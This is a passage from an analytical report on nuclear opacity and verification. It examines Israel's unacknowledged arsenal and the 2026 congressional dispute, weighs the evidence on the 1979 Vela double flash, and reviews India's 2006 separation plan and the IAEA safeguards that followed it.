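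Two senior officials slipped in December 2006 by speaking of Israel as a nuclear power. On 5 December Robert Gates, President George W. Bush's nominee for defense secretary, told a Senate committee that Iran was surrounded by nuclear powers, including "the Israelis to the west". Six days later Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, told a German broadcaster that Iran was aspiring to have nuclear weapons "as America, France, Israel, Russia". The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, wrote that Olmert had in effect confirmed the arsenal.

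Israeli politicians made cruder remarks during the war in Gaza. In October 2023 Tally Gotliv, a member of parliament from the ruling Likud party, called publicly for Israel to use its Jericho missile, a "doomsday weapon". The next month the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, told a radio interviewer that a nuclear strike on Gaza was "one of the possibilities". The government suspended him from the cabinet. SIPRI lists his remark as one of the rare times high-ranking Israeli officials have seemed to acknowledge the arsenal.

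Deliberate hints are more acceptable. In a speech on 14 July 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu mentioned a meeting with the head of Israel's atomic energy commission about a "textile factory", alluding to the cover story an Israeli official improvised for the Dimona building site in 1960.

Israel has therefore kept its promise not to declare its weapons, if only a formal statement of policy counts as a declaration. Olmert's list is the hardest case to square with this reading, because he was prime minister and speaking on camera, but both governments carried on as before. The understanding had no written terms and no outside judge, so a slip became a breach only if Washington chose to treat it as one.

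### How many warheads Israel has

The known terms of the 1969 understanding did not limit the size of Israel's arsenal. Because Israel publishes no figures, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) based its estimate largely on how much weapons-grade plutonium Israel had probably made and how many aircraft and missiles could deliver a bomb.

Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published the latest estimate of Israel's nuclear arsenal on 10 November 2026. They put it at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*.

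Israel probably has enough plutonium for many more than 90 warheads. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) reports that Kristensen and Knight-Boyle cite a stock of 800 to 1,000 kilograms in early 2025, enough for 160 to 250 warheads. That is four to five kilograms each, so 90 warheads would use roughly half the stock. The two researchers think that Israel holds some of the rest as a strategic reserve, and that the number of available missiles and aircraft also limits the arsenal. The Times of Israel's *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* (2026) reports that they believe Dimona is still producing warheads to replenish the stockpile but not to expand it.

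These figures are inferences, and other published estimates range from 70 to 300. The researchers' satellite images show that since 2021 Israel has been working on its biggest construction project at Dimona in decades, with a deep excavation and access tunnels near the reactor. Images from 2026 show a new circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle have no evidence that it is a second reactor, and say the work may be meant to extend the life of the old one, which Israeli officials have said they want to run until 2040. An IAEA inspector could probably determine the structure's purpose in a day, but the site is not under safeguards.

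### The dispute in Congress in 2026

The United States and Israel jointly went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. On 25 March, Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, asked Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, what nuclear capabilities Israel had. DiNanno said he could not answer.

On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio with 11 questions for his department. They asked what weapons Israel had, whether Dimona was producing plutonium, and whether Israel had told American officials when it might use a nuclear weapon. They also asked who had ordered the silence, whom it bound, and whether the administration would lift it. Cirincione reprints the letter in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*.

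Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, called this a rare challenge to the policy by members of Congress. Avner Cohen said the challenge broke a half-century taboo in American politics, according to *The Iran War Is Eroding Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* (2026).

The State Department told the lawmakers to ask Israel. At a hearing on 3 June, Castro called this "a very bizarre response" and asked Rubio directly whether Israel had nuclear weapons. Rubio said that "most of the world assesses that they do". He added that Israel had never acknowledged it and that the United States did not discuss it that way either, "as a feature of our foreign policy". CNN called this perhaps the frankest public assessment any American diplomat had given, though Rubio described only what most of the world believed and did not give his own government's view.

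Defenders of opacity mostly worry about an arms race. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. The region's governments already assume that Israel has the bomb, but their leaders can more easily ignore an arsenal that Israel has not acknowledged than one it has announced. Joe Cirincione, who wants the silence to end, accepts that it may have relieved some of this pressure on Arab governments in the early years.

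Another danger, raised by a reader replying to Cirincione, is that far-right ministers might feel free to make open nuclear threats without the taboo. Officials who talk about Israel's bomb are now reprimanded. Eliyahu's suspension suggests that the policy does impose some discipline, though it didn't prevent his remark.

Castro and his colleagues argue that the silence has become dangerous in wartime. American forces are fighting beside Israel, Iran has fired missiles at Dimona, and Congress does not know what would lead Israel to use a nuclear weapon or what Washington would do if it did. This is a strong argument for telling Congress but a weaker one for making the information public, because the administration could answer most of these questions in secret. Rubio called Castro's concerns "fair" and offered to answer more questions in a classified briefing.

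The lawmakers also want a consistent policy. Washington openly discusses the arsenals of the other nuclear-armed states but refuses to discuss Israel's, and it is asking Iran to forgo a weapon that its main regional enemy has. A nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia is also before Congress. But the lawmakers' evidence that the silence affects what Iran and Saudi Arabia do is weak. They quote the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, as saying in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did, which concerns Iran's weapons, not Israel's. They also cite the analyst Anthony Cordesman, who told Congress in 2015 that Iran's leaders could see "a very well developed Israeli nuclear missile force". If so, the silence hides little from Iran, and ending it might not change Iran's decisions.

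Acknowledging Israel's arsenal might do more for diplomacy. Cohen and Burr argued in 2006 that governments could not properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East while that arsenal was officially unacknowledged. They contrasted the secret 1969 understanding with the deal Washington was then negotiating with India, which had its problems but at least dealt with nuclear weapons openly. The House Democrats also cited India, writing that if acknowledging Israel's weapons caused trouble under American nonproliferation laws, Congress could pass an exemption, as it had for India in the Hyde Act.

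Some Israelis want more openness for a different reason. An essay from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, calls for a prompt but gradual move from "deliberate nuclear ambiguity" to "selective nuclear disclosure", so that Israel can use its weapons more explicitly to deter Iran and other enemies. This would breach the 1969 understanding far more directly than any slip so far, and Washington would have to decide whether it still cared about Israel's silence.

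According to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026), Castro told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* in November 2026 that he would keep seeking a clear answer from his own government, including by using the majority's powers in the next Congress. The same month, President Donald Trump said that the United States might end its nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year. Without that aid, US officials would have less reason to worry about what the Symington Amendment might require.

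## Israel's promise not to test, and the flash of September 1979

The 1969 understanding also required Israel not to test its weapons. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and it has dismissed the claim that it set off a nuclear explosion in the Indian Ocean in 1979, according to the NZ Herald. There is fairly strong evidence that somebody set off a nuclear explosion there, but the evidence that it was Israel is more circumstantial.

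### Why a test mattered

A country can build a simple fission bomb without testing it, as Israel apparently did in 1967. In a more advanced, two-stage weapon, a small fission bomb sets off a second, much more powerful stage, which fails if the first performs poorly. In a passage from his 2010 book, reproduced in *The Vela double flash* (2015), Avner Cohen argues that the first stage can't be relied on without a test, so Israel "had to test it somewhere" if it was moving toward such weapons. Weiss (2018), in *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal*, suggests a different purpose for a test, to simulate a nuclear artillery shell.

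A test would also have made opacity very hard to maintain. Foreign instruments can pick up the light, sound and fallout from an explosion, which makes it harder for governments to overlook than a minister's slip of the tongue. Even Rabin, who defined "introducing" nuclear weapons very narrowly, counted a test as introducing them.

### What the satellite recorded

At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to detect violations of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Vela 6911 carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, designed to recognize a nuclear fireball.

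A nuclear fireball brightens as it grows. Its outer layer, a shock front of hot air, then cools and dims while still blocking the light from the hotter gas inside. As the shock front expands further, it becomes transparent and lets that light escape, so the fireball brightens again. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), this second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy. Natural events might match a fireball's brightness or its timing, but not both.

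The timing of the flash also indicates the size of the explosion. Vela 6911 recorded a dip in brightness after 5 milliseconds and a second peak after 53, which fits a bomb of one or two kilotons.

*Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019) reports that the Vela satellites had detected 41 double flashes before this one, all from known nuclear tests. But they had also recorded about a hundred signals that nobody could explain, which analysts called the "zoo". Vela 6911 was ten years old and past its design life, and no other satellite saw the flash, perhaps because cloud blocked their view or the flash was outside it.

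The satellite's two sensors also gave conflicting readings. Light from an explosion 110,000 kilometers away should produce much the same reading in both, apart from a known difference in sensitivity. The first pulse did, and its readings matched those from 12 earlier nuclear explosions. But the more sensitive sensor recorded an unexpectedly bright second pulse. This suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite, which could produce different readings in sensors about 30 centimeters apart.

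### The White House panel

The first outside scientists to examine the signal thought it was probably nuclear. Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that in October 1979 a three-man panel sponsored by the CIA found it consistent with an explosion in the atmosphere. One of the three, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion. He also suggested that a larger group look for a combination of natural events that could have produced the same data.

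Later that month Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In May 1980 they concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". One member said the panel had started at four to one in favor of a nuclear explosion and ended at four to one against.

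The panel's main reason was the mismatch between the sensors. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked loose debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. A few fast particles would have caused the short first pulse, and a slower cloud of debris the longer second one. The panel did not insist on this explanation or model it.

Wright and De Geer think the satellite's shape makes it unlikely that debris from an impact caused the signal. Vela 6911 had 26 sides, 24 of them covered with solar panels, and the sensors looked out from the side facing Earth. Only an impact on one of the six neighboring panels could have sent debris straight into their view. When a fast particle hits a brittle solar panel, most of the debris flies off at right angles to the surface, which would have carried it away from the sensors. Some finer debris could have crossed their view,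 but it would have been hundreds or thousands of particles, with no obvious reason to arrive in two bursts.

The signal was also unlike anything in the zoo. It lasted 380 milliseconds, while no zoo signal lasted more than about 300, and none had a first pulse that looked nuclear in both sensors' readings. Wright and De Geer make an error in one supporting calculation. They estimate a probability of 0.017 that a zoo signal would resemble this one in brightness and length, and say this would happen once in 5,000 events, but 0.017 is about one in 59. Their better evidence is the shape of the pulses, which this calculation leaves out.

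They attribute the mismatch to stray light. A bhangmeter normally cancels out background light, such as sunlight reflected from Earth, but stops doing so once a flash triggers it. The background light then appears in the recording, usually after about 100 milliseconds. In later tests of Vela 6911, this sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2, early enough to distort a second peak at 53 milliseconds.

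Nobody can confirm that this happened on 22 September. From July 1972 to March 1978, the satellite lost the second half of every recording, the part in dispute, to a memory fault. Between March 1978 and the flash, it detected only one confirmed explosion, which was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. The panel therefore had no recent nuclear explosion to compare with the flash, a problem it did not mention in its report.

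The nuclear explanation also has a weak point, because the first pulse rose more slowly than in a normal airburst. American weapons scientists could reproduce the slow rise by assuming a small explosion near the surface with several tons of material around the bomb. Wright and De Geer think this suggests a barge. But in a simulation with 100 tons of seawater around the bomb, the first pulse disappeared.

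### The sound in the ocean

An explosion at the sea surface should also be audible under water. The ocean has a layer where sound travels more slowly than in the water above or below. Sound waves that leave this layer bend back into it, so they can travel thousands of kilometers without fading much.

The US Naval Research Laboratory searched for such a sound and sent the White House a 300-page report in June 1980. The report was still secret when De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstructed its findings, relying heavily on a declassified letter from Alan Berman, the laboratory's director of research. Three underwater microphones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, had picked up a sharp pulse about 300 times as strong as the background noise. They recorded it at 02:43 UTC, about 110 minutes after the flash.

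The way the pulse had spread out suggested that it had traveled about 10,000 kilometers. Sound moving at 1.5 kilometers per second covers that distance in 111 minutes, so it would have started within about a minute of the flash. The match is less precise than it looks, because an error of 1,000 kilometers in the distance would shift the start time by 11 minutes.

The laboratory placed the source near Prince Edward and Marion, two South African islands about 2,200 kilometers southeast of Cape Town. The islands lie southeast of Ascension, but this sound arrived from the south-southwest. De Geer and Wright think that it was an echo from an undersea ridge near the South Sandwich Islands and that underwater mountains weakened the direct sound. Such echoes are common, but the location is less certain if it depends on an echo.

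The White House panel thought the acoustic signals were weak, and noted 176 signals above the background in six and a half days. The laboratory had checked 30 days on either side of the flash and found no other signal with the same characteristics. De Geer and Wright suspect the two groups were discussing different recordings. Garwin and another panel member, Richard Muller, later said they did not think the panel had seen the laboratory's full report, which came out after the panel had finished its own.

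### Iodine in Australian sheep

Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that sheep take in with contaminated grass and store in their thyroids. Marston (1958), in *The Accumulation of Radioactive Iodine in the Thyroids of Grazing Animals*, found it in Australian livestock after atomic tests there in 1956. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so any found in a thyroid must be recent.

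Lester Van Middlesworth, of the University of Tennessee, regularly checked thyroids from a Melbourne slaughterhouse. He tested three batches from sheep slaughtered on 22 October, 5 November and 12 November 1979. He measured each batch for 1,000 minutes, looking for gamma rays with iodine-131's characteristic energy, and at first thought he had found none. When he measured the same glands again in February 1980, he realized that the first measurements had contained a faint signal that was now gone, as it would be if iodine-131 had caused it.

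In the October batch, De Geer and Wright count about 300 more gamma rays than the background explains, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand measurements. Van Middlesworth and two government specialists initially put the excess at 6, 5 and 1 standard deviations, before settling on 3.1 in 1981.

The weather fits as well. American government scientists calculated that a cloud from the Marion Island area would have passed over southeastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on the region's sheep pastures.

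But the amount of iodine was tiny, about 2 picocuries per gram of thyroid, compared with 100 to 1,000 after some French tests. More than 90 percent of any iodine from 22 September would have decayed before the first sheep were slaughtered. De Geer and Wright found no other fallout measurement in the southern hemisphere to support this one. A New Zealand laboratory reported fallout in rainwater but soon withdrew the finding, and the US Air Force found none in its air samples. De Geer and Wright think rain from a storm near the islands washed most of the fallout into the sea.

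### Was it a nuclear explosion?

The flash was probably a nuclear explosion. The meteoroid explanation requires an unlikely collision, and the acoustic evidence points to an explosion at around the right time. The iodine evidence is weaker than its thousand-to-one odds suggest, because investigators searched many kinds of records for confirmation and were bound to find some coincidences. For example, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the upper atmosphere that had only a one-in-50 chance of turning up at random, but the Naval Research Laboratory concluded that it was unrelated to the flash.

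People who worked on the case still disagree. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that, at a conference in November 2019, Muller put the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". He said the panel had written "probably not" only out of "scientific politeness", and accused its critics of confirmation bias. Two former analysts from the Livermore weapons laboratory considered the case not proven. The CIA had put the probability of a test at "90% plus".

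John Deutch, a senior Energy Department official in 1979, also doubts that there was a test. He recalled at the conference that the National Security Agency had searched its intercepts and found nothing. Cohen replied that very few Israelis would have known about a test, so there may have been nothing to intercept.

### Was it Israel?

The case that Israel was responsible rests largely on ruling out other countries. Weiss, a former Senate staff member who specialized in nuclear proliferation, argues that none of the five recognized nuclear powers needed a small secret test, and that India, Pakistan and South Africa could not have carried one out there. Israel had the ability and the motive.

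American officials suspected South Africa first. Two years earlier, Soviet and then American intelligence had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. John Despres, then a CIA specialist on proliferation, told the 2019 conference that South Africa didn't have enough enriched uranium for its device. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk disagreed about the uranium but said South Africa had no complete bomb to test. If either is right, South Africa could not have carried out a test alone.

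Several people with inside knowledge pointed to Israel. In February 1980 CBS News broadcast a report by Dan Raviv, its radio correspondent in Tel Aviv, that the flash was an Israeli test with South African help. One of his sources was Eliyahu Speiser, a member of Israel's parliament. Raviv had filed the story from Rome to avoid Israeli censorship, and Israel took away his press credentials. Around the same time, Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT, reportedly told Ruina, or hinted, that Israel was involved. Ruina told officials in Washington, who dismissed it.

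These accounts are all hearsay, and Cohen and Burr say they don't meet the standards of historical knowledge. Raviv's penalty doesn't confirm his story, because he had broken the censorship rules whether or not the story was true. The American embassy in Tel Aviv thought it would be "the height of folly" for Israel to test, especially with South Africa.

Israel and South Africa cooperated on nuclear matters. In 1977 Israel denied ever having worked with South Africa on nuclear weapons, but did not give Washington the "full and complete information" it wanted about other nuclear dealings. South African sources later confirmed that Israel had received natural uranium from South Africa and supplied it with tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's yield. This cooperation makes a joint operation more plausible but does not show that an Israeli ship was near Marion Island in September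 1979.

If the flash was a nuclear test, Israel is by far the most likely country to have carried it out, probably with South African help. No public evidence directly connects Israel to the flash.

### What an Israeli test would have triggered

| Rule | In force in September 1979? | Consequence of an Israeli test |
|---|---|---|
| The 1969 understanding | Yes, as far as is known | A broken promise, with no known penalty |
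| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes; Israel ratified it in 1964 | A treaty violation, with no penalty in the treaty itself |
| Glenn Amendment, 1977 | Yes | An end to American military aid, unless the president waived it |
| Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1978 | Yes | An end to American nuclear exports, unless the president waived it |
| Ban on loans from American banks | No; it dates from 1994 | None |

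The bank-loan ban should be considered separately from the other sanctions, although later accounts often describe them as a single package. The Nation (2024) quotes Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who includes the ban among the penalties for any Israeli test after 1977. Even without the ban, losing American military aid would have hurt Israel severely. The export cutoff would have mattered much less, since Dimona did not depend on American supplies.

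Carter could have waived the aid cutoff, but Weiss points out that he would have had to "face the issue". A waiver would have meant telling Congress that Israel had the bomb and had tested it, and that the United States would keep arming it anyway. It would also have ended the silence Washington had kept since 1969. According to Burr and Cohen, Kissinger had apparently briefed Carter, at Israel's request, on Nixon's bargain with Meir.

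### Did Washington avoid finding out?

Weiss has accused the Carter administration of a cover-up, most directly in *Israel's 1979 Nuclear Test and the U.S. Cover-up* (2011). By his account, the administration needed another explanation for the flash because it could neither punish Israel for a nuclear test nor be seen to let it off. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and sanctions would have angered many Jewish voters, who were important to the Democrats. But the administration had recently cut off aid to Pakistan over its secret nuclear program, as Weiss notes in his Fairewinds essay *Flash from the past*, so ignoring an Israeli test would have been a glaring double standard.

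The White House gave the panel a narrow task. Press limited it to technical questions, such as whether the signal had a natural cause or was a false alarm, so the panel had no reason to consider who might have tested a bomb or why. Cohen and Burr report that Alden Mullins, a former Livermore analyst, told the 2019 conference that Ruina had described his own job to him in 1985 as looking for "any other explanation" than a bomb. Muller denies that this was true of the other panelists. In June 1980 Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations".

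On the day of the flash, Carter listed the possibilities in his diary as "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". On 27 February 1980, after the panel had reached its preliminary conclusions, he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb, but his government never said so publicly.

There is much less evidence that anyone told the panel what to conclude. Garwin had proposed looking for natural explanations while he still thought a bomb was more likely, and the mismatch between the sensors was a real problem. Press urged the government to keep collecting data after the panel's preliminary findings. Berman (2019) recalls in *The VELA Incident* that Press had also invited him to the White House to discuss the flash, and Berman's laboratory produced some of the strongest evidence for a test. In the first weeks, State Department officials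 drew up plans to confront South Africa if it proved responsible, which they would hardly have done if they had already decided on a cover-up.

Despres offered a simpler explanation at the 2019 conference. He said officials wanted much stronger proof than the intelligence could provide before they would act, and that this was "generally convenient, both politically and diplomatically". If so, nobody had to pressure the scientists. His explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate plot does, though it still supports much of Weiss's charge. An administration that wanted to know whether Israel had tested could have given the panel a broader task, or asked it to reconsider in public once the Navy's full report was ready.

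The sanctions law was of little use because the government that would have had to punish Israel also decided whether Israel had broken it. As long as the government named no culprit, Carter did not have to cut off aid or justify a waiver. Weiss wrote in 2018 that the United States still officially neither admitted nor denied that a test had taken place.

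## India's plan to separate civilian from military nuclear sites

India's promises are easier to check than Israel's because India listed the sites it would open to inspectors, and the IAEA publishes a list, with dates, of those India has opened. India opened every reactor it had offered, on time. But it alone decided which sites were civilian, and its agreement with the IAEA lets some material move between inspected and uninspected sites.

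### What India offered in 2006

The Separation Plan of 2006 set out how India would carry out Prime Minister Singh's promise to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian sites to inspectors. According to the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' official text, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, both governments had agreed that the purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its nuclear weapons.

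India had 22 thermal power reactors, the ordinary kind, in operation or under construction. It offered to put 14 of them under safeguards in phases between 2006 and 2014, which would raise the share of thermal capacity open to inspectors from 19 to 65 percent. John Carlson, who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office from 1989 to 2010, counts only eight of the 14 as additions in *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* (2015), because the other six came from foreign suppliers and were already subject to safeguards.

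The eight reactors India held back were Kaiga 1 to 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Tarapur 3 and 4, according to *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (Ahmed, 2017). All eight are heavy-water reactors, which make it relatively easy to remove fuel early to obtain weapons-grade plutonium.

India also refused safeguards on its two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam. India's stated reason in the plan was that breeder technology was still at the research stage. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Department of Atomic Energy, was more direct. In remarks that Ahmed quotes, he said the breeders could not go on the civilian list because India needed them both for long-term energy security and for "the minimum credible deterrent".

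India promised to shut down the CIRUS research reactor permanently in 2010, and did so. CIRUS and a larger research reactor, Dhruva, were the chief sources of India's weapons-grade plutonium, according to *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards*, an article in an Indian strategic affairs journal. India did not have to account for the plutonium CIRUS had already made, and Dhruva stayed outside safeguards.

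The plan's other offers varied in value:

- India would offer parts of its fuel-making complex at Hyderabad for safeguards by 2008.
- It would open storage pools for spent fuel at Tarapur and in Rajasthan between 2006 and 2009.
- Inspectors could monitor a reprocessing plant at Tarapur after 2010, but only in "campaign" mode, meaning during runs that handled safeguarded fuel.
- Three heavy-water plants would become civilian, but India did not consider them relevant for safeguards.
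- Nine research institutions would also become civilian. They included a mathematics institute and a cancer center, and the plan itself called them "safeguards-irrelevant".

India said it would place all future civilian power and breeder reactors under safeguards too, but it kept "the sole right to determine such reactors as civilian".

### Why India kept so much back

India said it was the only nuclear-armed state whose program had not begun as a dedicated military one. It described its weapons work as an offshoot of research on nuclear power, and therefore "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". India argued that separating civilian from military work would be hard for a country with a small nuclear industry, and that it could not be expected to adopt solutions suited to much larger programs.

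The plan defined a civilian facility as "one that India has determined not to be relevant to its strategic programme". India would keep a site off the civilian list if safeguards there might harm national security, or if the site was in "a larger hub of strategic significance", even if it did not normally do weapons work. A reactor did not count as civilian just because it supplied electricity to the public.

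Under that definition, India could hardly break its promise to open all its civilian reactors to inspectors, because any reactor it wanted to keep closed to them did not count as civilian. Its promise to open 14 existing reactors was much firmer because it specified a number and a deadline.

The historical argument has some merit, since India did use a civilian reprocessing plant for its weapons, but shared origins don't explain why ordinary power stations had to stay closed to inspectors. The article in the Indian journal argued that separation looked "eminently feasible", since the weapons-grade plutonium came mainly from two research reactors and India could have declared all its power plants civilian. In 2005 India's foreign secretary said it made "no sense" to keep civilian facilities off the list if India wanted the widest possible cooperation. The plan did not give a separate reason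 for each of the eight power reactors. Kakodkar's remark about the breeders suggests that India also wanted to keep the option of using some civilian technology for weapons.

### How a site comes under safeguards

The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* show that India's older safeguards agreements mostly covered particular imports, such as Soviet heavy water in 1977, a Soviet power station in 1988 and French nuclear material in 1989. For the new deal, India asked for an "umbrella agreement" to which it could add sites one by one, according to a 2008 IAEA note to its board. The resulting agreement, known by its document number, INFCIRC/754, entered into force on 11 May 2009. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) has an annex for listed sites, which was blank when the two sides signed.

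A site joins the list in four steps:

1. India files a general declaration of its civilian facilities, once it has decided that conditions are right.
2. India notifies the IAEA in writing that it is offering a particular site. The decision is India's alone, and safeguards apply from the day the notice arrives.
3. Within four weeks, India sends a list of all nuclear material at the site. For sites already under an older agreement, it sends the information which that agreement requires.
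4. India provides design information, so that the IAEA can work out how to monitor the site. If India considers a design sensitive, IAEA staff have to examine it in India.

An unlisted plant also comes under safeguards while it holds imported uranium that is itself under safeguards. India must give notice before moving the uranium there, and may move it only after the IAEA confirms that it has arranged to monitor it.

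Once a site is on the list, its operators keep accounting and operating records for at least two years and India sends regular reports to the IAEA. Inspectors audit these, measure and sample the nuclear material, and check the plant's instruments and operations. They can't run equipment themselves or tell the staff what to do. If a report raises questions or something unforeseen happens, the IAEA may carry out a special inspection.

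The number of routine inspections depends on how much nuclear material a reactor holds, uses or could produce in a year, measured in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, as do ten tonnes of natural uranium. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram gets no routine inspections. A reactor with between 55 and 60 gets up to 12 a year. If it has more than 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times. The agreement requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

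If a question arises about India's compliance with the agreement, the IAEA must give India a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion. If the agency's board finds that India has broken the agreement, it must call on India to remedy the breach immediately. If India does not do so within a reasonable time, the board may impose the penalties in the IAEA's statute.

### How safeguards can end

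India can't take a working reactor off the list of safeguarded sites by giving notice. Safeguards on a listed site end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for nuclear work relevant to safeguards. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers, or until both sides agree to end it.

Safeguards on nuclear material can end more easily. India can return the material to the supplier under certain conditions, or use it up. With the IAEA's agreement, India can also substitute material of the same element that contains at least as much fissile material, at a similar or higher concentration. India therefore can't normally put plutonium from an ordinary power reactor under safeguards and take out the same weight of weapons-grade plutonium. The agreement's one exception to the same-element rule allows the IAEA to accept plutonium in place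 of the uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

### The disputed "corrective measures"

The preamble seems to qualify all this by allowing India to take "corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation of its civilian nuclear reactors" if foreign fuel supplies stop. None of the agreement's 130 numbered paragraphs defines those measures.

The Separation Plan linked India's acceptance of safeguards to assurances about its fuel supply. The United States said it would help India get reliable access to fuel and support an Indian fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its reactors. If supplies still failed, the two countries would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. "Taking this into account", India would accept safeguards "in perpetuity".

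India might therefore argue that a fuel cutoff released it from permanent safeguards. The preamble would support that argument, because it describes access to the international fuel market as "an essential basis" of India's consent. Critics writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2008) urged the IAEA's board to seek clarification before it voted and to reject any reading inconsistent with permanent safeguards. The board approved the text with the phrase still undefined.

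The operative paragraphs give India little support. Under them, the purpose of safeguards is to prevent the withdrawal of material from civilian use "at any time", and a fuel cutoff is not listed among the ways safeguards can end. India must report without delay if a breach of a supply arrangement disrupts a listed site, but the agreement gives it no right to expel inspectors. The phrase also has a less alarming reading, in which India could keep a listed reactor running on its own uranium while the plutonium made there remained under safeguards.

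This second reading fits the text better, but no outside court or arbitrator is assigned to choose between them. The agreement calls for consultation and negotiation, and India may ask the IAEA's board to consider questions of interpretation. The dispute would matter most during a fuel cutoff, when India would have the strongest incentive to read the phrase broadly.

### What India has put on the list

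The annex began to fill up in October 2009. The updated list in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) gives the date on which each notice arrived:

| Reactors | Notice received | Relation to the 2006 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | 16 October 2009 | Promised, and already under safeguards |
| Rajasthan 1 and 2 | 16 October 2009 | Promised, and already under safeguards |
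| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 16 October 2009 | Promised, and subject to safeguards anyway as foreign-supplied reactors |
| Rajasthan 5 and 6 | 19 October 2009 | Promised |
| Rajasthan 3 and 4 | 9 March 2010 | Promised |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 3 December 2010 | Promised |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 12 December 2014 | Promised |
| Kakrapar 3 and 4 | 11 September 2017 | Additional |
| Kudankulam 3 and 4 | 7 May 2018 | Additional |
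| Rajasthan 7 and 8 | 23 December 2019 | Additional |

India listed the last two of the 14 promised reactors 19 days before the end of 2014. It has since added six more, for a total of 20.

India was less punctual with its other sites. It listed six plants at the Hyderabad fuel complex in October 2009, after the plan's 2008 target, though the safeguards agreement had been in force for only five months. India added the Tarapur storage pool, due by 2009, in December 2012. The Rajasthan pool, due at the same time, was still not on the list in August 2020. The agreement has no penalty for such delays because it lets India decide when to give notice of each site. The Tarapur reprocessing plant is not on the list either, but India had offered only temporary safeguards there.

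A store for nuclear material at Tarapur joined the list in March 2014, and a fuel factory at Kota, in Rajasthan, joined in August 2020, bringing the total to 29 facilities. The index to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* shows one later addition, published on 13 January 2023.

The new reactors are the best evidence of how India has used its right to decide which reactors to place under safeguards. It had little choice about Kudankulam 3 and 4, because they are Russian-supplied. But Kakrapar 3 and 4 and Rajasthan 7 and 8 are of Indian design, and India could have kept them out of safeguards. In May 2017 Ahmed expected these four to add to India's unsafeguarded capacity, but India listed Kakrapar 3 and 4 for safeguards that September.

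Trade probably had much to do with India's decision to list the new reactors. A listed reactor can run on imported uranium, and India has limited uranium of its own. Foreign companies also use the list to decide what they may sell and to whom, and the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls recommends that exporters regularly check the latest version. Keeping the new reactors off the list would have made them harder to supply.

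MP-IDSA's *SHANTI Act and India’s Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* explains that the act, which became law in December 2025, is meant to bring private companies into nuclear power. Under the safeguards agreement, the Indian government will still choose which Indian-designed reactors to offer for inspection, and it will have more of these decisions to make.

### What the IAEA can conclude about India

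The IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities" in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency therefore reported no diversion from India's listed sites.

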